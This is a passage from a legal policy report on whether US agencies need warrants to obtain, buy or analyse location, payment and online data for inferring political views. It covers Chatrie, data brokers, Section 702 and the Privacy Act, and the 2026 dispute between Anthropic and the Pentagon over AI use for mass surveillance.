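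Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, expects judges to weaken the new protection over time. Judges mostly rule on searches that found evidence against the defendant, and they can't consider the privacy of bystanders whose records the police also saw. Google had objected to 3,000 judge-signed geofence warrants as too broad, and the police didn't pursue 2,500 of them. This suggests judges had approved many warrants the police didn't badly need, but it doesn't show that judges will be as lenient now that the Supreme Court has called these demands searches.

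### What the doctrine still covers

The table shows the law that applies when an agency gets the records that political models use, either by demanding them from a company or by reading them where they are public. Whether an agency can avoid these rules by buying the records is a separate question.

| Records | Settled | Still argued |
|---|---|---|
| Phone location | Demanding them is a search, even for two hours | What a valid warrant for many phones must contain |
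| Bank and card payments | No search, under *Miller* | Whether *Miller* can survive for detailed digital records |
| Web searches and browsing | No Supreme Court ruling | Whether people share these voluntarily |
| Emails and chatbot conversations | The *Chatrie* majority treats stored emails as the user's own | Whether the same goes for what people type to a chatbot |
| Posts and Likes that anyone can see | Reading them is no search | Whether collecting years of them can become one |

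#### Card purchases

*Miller*, which concerned bank records, is still good law, and Alito pointed out how awkward this is. Cards are about as hard to live without as phones, and Alito quoted an earlier dissent in which Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that bank records can show which political and religious organisations a person gives to. Conway and Boxell used such donations to label the cardholders in their model. Alito asked whether the police would need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Venmo payments, and answered that these fall squarely within the third-party doctrine. No other justice joined that passage, and the majority didn't respond to it.

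Laperruque and Ringrose, who favour strong privacy rules, read *Chatrie* as setting a two-part test, under which the doctrine no longer applies if the data are highly sensitive and the person shared them for some reason other than wanting the company to see or use them. Kagan didn't state a formal test, but the two parts match the two differences her opinion drew between location records and bank records.

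Card payments might pass the first part, given how well they could be used to distinguish donors to opposing causes. They would have more trouble with the second, because a customer gives a bank the details of a payment so that the bank will pay, which makes the bank an intended recipient. On this reading *Miller* still holds, and payment records are among the least protected even though they are some of the most politically revealing in this report. This might change for a payment app that also logs where each purchase happened, a case Alito raised using Apple Pay as an example.

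#### Searches and browsing

The closest recent decision is *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, from Pennsylvania's Supreme Court in December 2025. Police asked Google who had searched for an assault victim's name or address shortly before the attack. Google found two searches for the address from an internet connection at Kurtz's home, and DNA later matched, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog. The lead opinion, which lacked a majority, held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary, unprotected web searches because using the internet is voluntary in a way that using a mobile phone isn't, according to Kim in *Pennsylvania Supreme Court (Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court)*.

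Six months later, *Chatrie* rejected much the same argument about voluntary use, at least for phones. According to NC Criminal Law, the doctrine's future for digital information is therefore in serious doubt. A narrow reading of *Chatrie* could still preserve the Pennsylvania result, but it would be odd, because a search typed into a phone might then be protected when the same search on a home computer was not. The law professor Orin Kerr similarly said in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* that people may now have more constitutional privacy for what they do on their phones than for what they do at home.

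Gorsuch's property approach offers another route. He cited a 2023 decision in which Colorado's highest court found that police who copied a suspect's search history had interfered with the suspect's possessory interest in it. Under this approach, whether users own their browsing history may depend on the company's terms of service. An account history that the user can edit and delete would be easier to call the user's property than a site's own log of its visitors.

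#### Likes and public posts

Under *Katz*, the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public, so an officer who reads a public post or sees that someone has publicly liked a politician's page hasn't conducted a search. *Chatrie*'s reasoning about sharing doesn't protect the user either, because they want others to see this activity. In *United States v. Meregildo* (2012), a federal judge in New York held that a Facebook user who limits posts to friends takes the risk that a friend will show them to the police. The comparison with stored emails is stronger when the government demands those posts from the company instead.

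This leaves the people who state their politics openly with the least Fourth Amendment protection. They are also the people whom models classify best.

### Is an inference a search?

Suppose an agency lawfully holds records such as ten years of someone's public posts about cars and cooking, and uses a language model to estimate the person's political party from them. The agency has collected nothing new, but it now has a guess about something the person never posted.

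#### Kyllo and Carpenter

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house from the street. The image showed that part of the roof and one wall were unusually hot, and the agents correctly inferred that someone was growing marijuana under lamps inside. The dissenters argued that the agents had only made inferences from heat that had already left the house. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search". The Court held that the imaging was a search even though it hadn't directly shown any private activity.

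The government made a similar argument in *Carpenter*, saying the tower records were too imprecise to place the suspect at the robberies by themselves. Roberts replied that the Court had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search," quoting Scalia's phrase from *Kyllo*. A demand for location records is therefore a search even if a model must still infer someone's politics from them.

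In both cases the government had first collected something protected, so they don't establish that drawing an inference is itself a search, though they are sometimes read that way. In a footnote to *Kyllo*, Scalia wrote that if the dissenters meant only that an inference is not a search, the majority agreed. The most natural reading of current law is therefore that running a model over lawfully held records isn't a search, however private the conclusion.

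#### Cases where analysis counted separately

Some precedents support the other side. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated the chemical analysis of a urine sample as a further invasion of privacy after the collection itself, because the analysis can reveal medical facts such as pregnancy or epilepsy. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court held that police needed a warrant to search a phone they had lawfully taken from someone they arrested.

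*United States v. Hasbajrami* comes closest to addressing database searches. The government had collected communications under a foreign surveillance law that doesn't require individual warrants, and FBI agents later searched the stored messages. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that such a search is a separate Fourth Amendment event and must itself be reasonable. A trial judge later ruled that the agents had generally needed a warrant, but allowed the evidence under the good-faith exception.

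In these cases the analysis revealed something that was already private, such as the contents of a body, a phone or a message. Public posts aren't private, and a model that guesses an author's party from them estimates how often people who write like this belong to it. It doesn't uncover a fact stored in the posts, as a urine test does with a sample. The precedents would support protection more strongly if an agency got someone's emails for a fraud investigation and then used a model to search them for signs of political views.

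#### Kerr's objections to the mosaic theory

The mosaic theory would go further, because it allows a collection of unprotected facts to become protected. It fits political inference well, since models also add up many weak clues. The best-known criticism is Kerr's 2012 article *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. Courts had traditionally judged each step of an investigation separately, asking whether that step was a search. The mosaic theory asks them to judge the steps together, and Kerr argued that this raises questions they can't answer consistently:

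- How much information makes a mosaic, and does the answer depend on what the police actually worked out or on what they could have?
- Which observations count? If one agency reads a person's posts and another films them at a rally, do the two add up?
- When does the search begin? A first day of tracking may be lawful when it happens and become part of a search four weeks later.
- What would a warrant for a mosaic say, and which evidence should a court exclude if the police didn't get one?

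Kerr concluded that courts should drop the theory and leave new surveillance methods to legislatures unless a particular step is itself a search. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), Kerr applied the older approach to *Chatrie*, arguing that getting the records was likely not a search of Chatrie's papers.

Machine learning makes some of these questions harder. An agency might hold a million people's posts for years before anyone builds a model that can infer political views from them. If using the model counts as a search under the mosaic theory, the agency would have conducted that search by running new software on records that were each lawful to collect.

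#### Replies to Kerr

Some supporters of the theory accept that it needs clearer lines and want legislation to draw them. In 2012, Christopher Slobogin proposed a statute that would require stronger justification for longer surveillance. David Gray and Danielle Citron instead argued in *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (2013) that courts should ask whether a technology is capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance. If it is, every use of it would need regulation, regardless of how long the surveillance lasted.

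Kagan's opinion in *Chatrie* resembles this second reply. The majority shared Kerr's concern about line-drawing and avoided the problem by protecting phone location records regardless of how much time they cover. The mosaic theory is now mostly unnecessary for those records.

The same solution doesn't work for public posts, because if reading any amount counted as a search, an officer would need a warrant to read a single post. A court that wanted to protect people from political profiling would have to decide how much reading, or what kind of analysis, counts as a search, which brings back Kerr's questions. It could look at the tool, as Gray and Citron suggest, and treat running a model on a whole population as a search while leaving an officer free to read one person's posts. No Supreme Court decision yet supports that distinction for material anyone can see.

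A model's accuracy could also complicate deciding whether its use is a search. Kagan repeated an old rule that a search is lawful or unlawful when it starts, whatever it turns up, so officers must be able to tell in advance whether they need a warrant. But if the intrusion is learning someone's politics, using a model that does barely better than chance is a very small intrusion, and a court might need to know the error rate to decide whether a search had occurred. A court could avoid this problem by treating the attempt as the intrusion, just as an officer who opens an empty drawer has still searched it.

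Even a perfect model of political loyalty couldn't justify a warrant by itself, because probable cause requires a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime, and belonging to a party or opposing the president isn't a crime. But an agency could use the model's guesses without a warrant to decide whose public posts to read next or whose visa to review. If such decisions punish people for their views, the First Amendment limits them more directly than the Fourth does, and courts in Massachusetts and California relied on it in the cases about noncitizen students.

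## Buying data instead of demanding it

An agency that demands a phone's location history from the company holding it now generally needs a warrant, but a broker may sell the agency similar records. In *Chatrie*, the police had compelled Google to hand over its records, so the justices didn't have to decide whether buying them is also a search. Resch argues in *Surveillance for Sale* that, because of this gap, an agency's access to the data depends on its budget instead of on probable cause.

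### The argument that agencies may buy

The government argues that the Fourth Amendment restrains officials who intrude or compel, and that buying data does neither because the company chooses to sell it. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in January 2021, when it told Congress that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercial data for intelligence purposes.

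Some older cases support the agency. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a detective bought two magazines in an adult bookshop and used them as evidence of obscenity. The Supreme Court held that this was neither a search, since the shop was open to the public, nor a seizure, since the clerk had sold the magazines willingly. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Court held that the agents could look at what the employees had already found, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't bind private parties acting on their own.

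Agencies also argue that if an advertiser can buy a record of someone's movements on the open market, that person can hardly expect it to be private only from the police. Kerr, the critic of the mosaic theory, argued in a 2021 essay that existing doctrine generally leaves such purchases unregulated.

### The argument that the warrant rule follows the data

The opposing view is that *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protect a person's interest in the record of their movements, and that buying the record invades this interest as much as demanding it does. Jake Laperruque, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, compared buying data to police paying a landlord $100 for a key to a tenant's home. The comparison has support in case law. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord can't consent to a search of a tenant's house, and in 1964 that a hotel clerk can't consent to a search of a guest's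 room.

The two lines of cases differ in whose interest the seller gives up. The magazines in *Macon* belonged to the shop, while the contents of a rented house belong to the tenant. A broker's data fit neither case neatly, because the broker lawfully holds a copy but the copy describes someone who never dealt with the broker and probably doesn't know it exists.

Kagan's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Chatrie* contains wording that helps each side. Near the beginning, she wrote that police intrude on a protected interest when they "demand the information", which fits the government's distinction. But in the holding she referred to officers who "access" Location History, and said it doesn't matter that a technology company handed the records over. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that payment shouldn't matter either, because Kagan rejected the idea that people give up their privacy just by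 using a phone normally. They add that people whose prayer or flashlight app quietly sends their data to a broker have agreed to even less than Google's users had.

The claim that anyone can buy the data is also weaker than it sounds. Companies generally don't offer the public location tools built for investigators, and few individuals could afford a national feed of phone locations or would know how to search it, so a court could reasonably treat this market as very different from a bookshop.

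Gorsuch's property approach could lead to a different result, because it relied partly on Google's promise to keep others out of the records. An app whose terms allow it to share locations with "partners" has made no such promise, so its users might have a weaker claim. Gorsuch's opinion also cites the rule that the Fourth Amendment covers private parties who act as the government's agents. If an agency told a broker which people or places to track, the broker would look more like a government agent than an ordinary seller.

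According to Laperruque and Ringrose, ICE makes a narrower argument, that purchases raise no Fourth Amendment concern if the data carry advertising identifiers instead of phone numbers. *Chatrie* makes this hard to defend. The first batch of records that Google supplied had no names either, and the Court sent the case back for judges to review every step of the search, including the release of that batch. Research on unique movement patterns also weakens ICE's argument.

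*Chatrie* seems to have weakened the government's case for buying location data without a warrant, but it didn't address *Macon* or the rule about private parties. The dispute matters less for most other data. *Miller* still lets agencies get card and bank records without a warrant, so buying them saves paperwork but doesn't bypass any constitutional requirement.

### Why no court has settled it

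Writing after *Chatrie*, Resch found no court that had directly decided whether buying brokered location data violates the Fourth Amendment. The closest thing to a test came from an arson investigation.

Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Cloud Secure Major Privacy Victory* (2026) describes how the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) used Webloc, a Penlink tool that draws on advertising data. The ATF had run 341 searches, of which 222 were tied to active case numbers, 64 related to violent crime and 55 were for training and demonstrations. In one case, investigators looked up the devices near a defence contractor's offices at the time of a fire. The prosecutor and the judge were uneasy about using data obtained without a warrant, so the ATF got a court order for bulk cell tower records instead. In June 2026, six days after its director met staff for Wyden and Representative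 Michael Cloud, the ATF told the two lawmakers it had cancelled the contract.

The episode shows that officials doubted the practice would survive in court, but the judge who was uncomfortable with it did not rule on it. The replacement was also open to challenge because some judges now consider tower dumps unconstitutional. Representative Michael Cloud's *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* notes that other agencies continue the practice.

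Wyden's staff had also warned the ATF that the sale itself was unlawful. They said that Oregon, Maryland, Virginia and Connecticut ban the sale of such data, and that the FTC had held that selling sensitive location data to government agencies is illegal. The record doesn't fully support the claim about the FTC, because the agency's cases against brokers ended in settlements, and the Venntel settlement has exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

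Judges review few data purchases because few people learn of them. Much of what the public knows comes from congressional questions and from records released through lawsuits, such as the Department of Homeland Security documents that the American Civil Liberties Union published in January 2026 (Yu, 2026). A purchase can also stay out of court when an agency uses the data to find a suspect and then collects separate evidence for the trial.

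Lawyers disagree about how much *Chatrie* will change this. A practice advisory from NACDL, the national association of defence lawyers, suggests that the decision could help limit access through brokers. Laperruque and Ringrose also expect it to help, but they think Congress could act faster than the courts, noting that *Chatrie* took more than seven years to get from the warrant to the Supreme Court. Don Bell of the Constitution Project made the same case for legislation to CyberScoop.

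### The gap in the Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act, the main statute on company records, in 1986, before the modern data market existed. It covers companies that provide the public with communication services, such as email, or with remote storage and computing. The act treats the contents of messages differently from other customer records, such as when and where customers logged in.

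| A covered company wants to give | To a government agency | To a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of messages | Generally only with legal process | Generally forbidden |
| Other customer records | Generally only with legal process | Allowed |

The gap is in the bottom right-hand cell. An email provider can't simply sell its login records to the FBI, but the Act lets it sell them to a marketing company. The Act doesn't stop that company from reselling them to the FBI, because it isn't a communications provider. The Act may not cover many weather, fitness and shopping apps at all.

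The Right to Financial Privacy Act has a similar weakness. It limits what federal agencies can get from a bank, but not what they can get from a broker that has collected purchase histories from shops.

*Chatrie* may give agencies more reason to buy data if it makes records harder to demand while leaving purchases as easy as before. Companies have typically given police some customer records in response to a court order that requires less than probable cause. ZwillGen (2026), a law firm, advises that such orders may no longer be enough for records as sensitive as location data.

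Congress could extend the Act to more companies. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) mentions a pending Senate bill, S. 3893, that would apply parts of the wider statute containing the Act to certain other service providers. Congress could also regulate the buyer.

### The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act

The best-known proposal to regulate the buyer is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which Wyden first introduced in 2021. The House of Representatives passed a version in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. That version would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from giving anything of value for certain records about people in the United States and Americans abroad, namely those from communications companies, online accounts and electronic devices. Agencies would have had to use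 legal process to get them, and courts couldn't have admitted records obtained in violation of the ban.

The 2024 bill would have protected location data much more than shopping records. It covered a phone's movements because they came from an electronic device, but its definitions seem to have left out a supermarket's record of what a customer bought at the till with a loyalty card. The bill also would not have stopped an officer from reading public posts, which reveal more about politics than most purchases do.

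Senator Ron Wyden later made the proposal part of a larger bill, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026). Title II has the same name as the earlier bill, and its only section prohibits federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. A summary from Representative Zoe Lofgren describes a ban on buying by the federal government in general. The difference matters because intelligence agencies are among the main buyers.

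The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in the spring, with no vote scheduled, according to *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* on the campaign site ModernAction. *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*, from the watchdog group POGO, reports that a rival bill, Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee's SAFE Act, also addresses data brokers. Neither bill has become law.

In 2025 Montana became the first state to bar its own agencies from buying sensitive personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. State laws like this don't bind federal agencies.

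### The fight over Section 702

Supporters of a purchase ban hoped to attach it to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress had to renew in 2026. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also collect Americans' messages with those foreigners, which they can later search by an American's name. The government estimates that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this collection, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

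Reformers therefore wanted a warrant requirement for searches about Americans and an end to government purchases of data from brokers. The warrant requirement failed in the House in 2024 on a 212 to 212 tie. In April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 to extend Section 702 for three years without a warrant requirement, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). The Senate declined to take up that bill, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, and Congress instead passed a 45-day extension, its second short extension that month.

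Seven Republican senators joined almost every Democrat to block another extension in early June, according to Common Dreams (2026), and the House rejected a further one on 11 June. Talks had broken down over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) describes the programme's lapse at midnight on 12 June as the first since Congress enacted it in 2008.

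The lapse didn't stop the surveillance, because the law lets collection continue until a special court's annual approval of the programme's rules runs out. The court last approved them on 17 March 2026, so companies must keep complying until March 2027. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) blamed the impasse on Republican leaders, who had refused to allow votes on reform.

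In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do so through the annual defence bill. Two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, but Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections, so waiting probably improves the reformers' chances. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

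Renewing Section 702 without changes would not affect data purchases, because Section 702 doesn't govern them. If it lapsed permanently, agencies could still buy data, and might well buy more.

### The intelligence agencies' own rules

Without a statute, the main limits on intelligence purchases are rules that the agencies have set for themselves. The common framework of May 2024 has stricter requirements for data it defines as sensitive. Before collecting such data, an agency must record why it needs them, where they came from and what privacy risks they pose. It must then choose safeguards, such as limiting who can search the data, requiring approval for searches about Americans and keeping logs for auditors. It must also check periodically whether it still needs the data.

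Such rules can have real effects, as the Defense Intelligence Agency's few searches of its American phone data suggest. But the framework leaves the decision to the agency that wants the data. No judge reviews the purchase, a new director can rewrite the policy, and people whose records an agency buys can't sue to enforce it.

The framework also doesn't forbid agencies from inferring people's politics. Separate guidelines approved by the attorney general bar intelligence agencies from collecting information about Americans solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects. The word "solely" narrows that ban considerably, because an analyst who buys location data from a rally to look for foreign agents has a second purpose, even if most of the phones belong to ordinary marchers.

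### Records of political activity

The Privacy Act of 1974 has a stricter rule that applies to both police and intelligence agencies. A federal agency may not keep a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights unless a statute or the person authorises it, or unless the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". The Act defines keeping a record to include collecting and using it, so buying the record doesn't avoid the rule. Agencies can exempt their files from much of the Act, but not from this rule.

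The law enforcement exception is broad. In *MacPherson v. IRS* (1986), tax agents had attended a tax protester's public speeches, taken notes and bought tapes, although they weren't investigating the speaker for any crime. A federal appeals court let the agency keep the records because of its wider interest in tax protests, but it warned that such files could discourage speech and said courts should judge each case on its facts.

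Courts also disagree about how long the exception lasts. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the same appeals court ordered the bureau to delete a memo about the editors of an antiwar website because the FBI couldn't show that keeping it served any authorised activity. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., had ruled in 1996 that an agency can keep lawfully collected records without a current investigation.

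The rule is harder to apply to political inferences. A list of phones at a rally records how people used their right to assemble, at least once an agency links the phones to names. A model's estimate that someone is 70% likely to be a Democrat may not describe anything the person did, since they may never have expressed a political view. A court could still treat the estimate as a record of political belief. That reading seems closer to the Act's purpose, but the wording is open to dispute.

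The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it wouldn't have helped most of the foreign students whose names analysts reviewed in 2025. A person who wants damages must also prove that the agency broke the rules intentionally or wilfully, and the Supreme Court held in 2012 that distress alone isn't enough for an award.

### Membership lists and the freedom to associate

The First Amendment protects the privacy of political membership. In the 1950s, Alabama tried to drive out the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a state court fined the group $100,000 for refusing to hand over its members' names. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Members whose names had become public earlier had lost jobs and faced threats, and the Court recognised that people might avoid joining a group if the state can learn who belongs to it.

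In 2021 the Court used this reasoning to strike down a California rule requiring charities to report their major donors to the state. California had promised to keep the names confidential, but the Court held that disclosure to the state can deter people even if the names never become public. This supports an argument against political profiling, since the government's knowledge alone can cause harm.

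Both cases, however, involved demands. An agency that buys phone records and works out who attends a group's meetings hasn't ordered the group to disclose anything. Its members could fairly answer that they are just as exposed, and opponents of purchases make a similar argument under the Fourth Amendment. Members may even be worse off, because a membership list is usually right about who belongs, while an inferred list would include non-members such as the caretaker and the neighbours.

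### Who can sue

Anyone who brings such a claim must first show standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy. Two Supreme Court decisions make this hard when surveillance is secret.

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs challenged an Army programme that had gathered information on civilians' political activity, mostly from news reports and from agents who attended public meetings. They said it discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled against them by 5 to 4, holding that fear caused by the mere existence of a surveillance programme isn't an injury unless the government has harmed the plaintiffs or specifically threatens to.

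In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged Section 702 because they often spoke to foreigners whom the government was likely to target. The Court ruled against them 5 to 4, holding that they were only guessing that the government would intercept their calls, and that they couldn't create an injury by spending money on precautions such as travelling to meet people in person.

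Under these decisions, someone who suspects that a broker sold records of their movements to an agency will usually lose in court without proof of the sale. The professors who challenged the deportation campaign had a much stronger case because the government had arrested people and publicised the arrests. People can therefore challenge what an agency does with political information more easily than its decision to collect it.

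A criminal trial is another route, since a defendant can object to evidence, but only if the defendant knows where it came from. The foreign intelligence law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence derived from Section 702, but Agron Hasbajrami learned that his case involved such evidence only after pleading guilty. No comparable statute requires prosecutors to disclose that an investigation began with a data purchase.

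### The Pentagon and commercial AI models

In 2026 purchased data also became an issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and the companies that supply its AI. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed it to use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second restriction in a statement on 26 February. He noted that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. These scattered records are often harmless individually, but AI could automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. Amodei thought this was legal only because the law hadn't caught up with the technology.

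The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was already illegal, and that it wouldn't let a company dictate operational decisions. The two sides could sound close because "surveillance" has no agreed meaning here. If buying and analysing data is lawful, a contract for all lawful purposes permits it, even if both parties condemn mass surveillance. The Atlantic reported that the talks broke down partly over the analysis of bulk data about Americans.

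On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI said it also opposed domestic mass surveillance, but its published terms allowed all lawful purposes and relied largely on existing law. Critics pointed out that this law allows the government to buy data.

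A few days later OpenAI announced extra wording that bars the intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially bought personal data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The new wording addressed the specific gap Amodei had described, but terms such as "intentional" and "deliberate" leave room for searches that pick up Americans' data incidentally. The parties can also change the contract, and the people it protects can't enforce it.

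Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The lawsuits concern how the government treated Anthropic, so neither can settle whether the Pentagon may analyse purchased data about Americans.

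No single company's terms could settle the question either. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, points out that brokers sell federal agencies ready-made AI analysis as well as data. It adds that the Department of Homeland Security has bought tools from Palantir and Babel Street that combine social media monitoring with visa records to produce automated threat assessments. An agency that can't get the terms it wants from one supplier can go to another, or run a downloadable model on its own computers.
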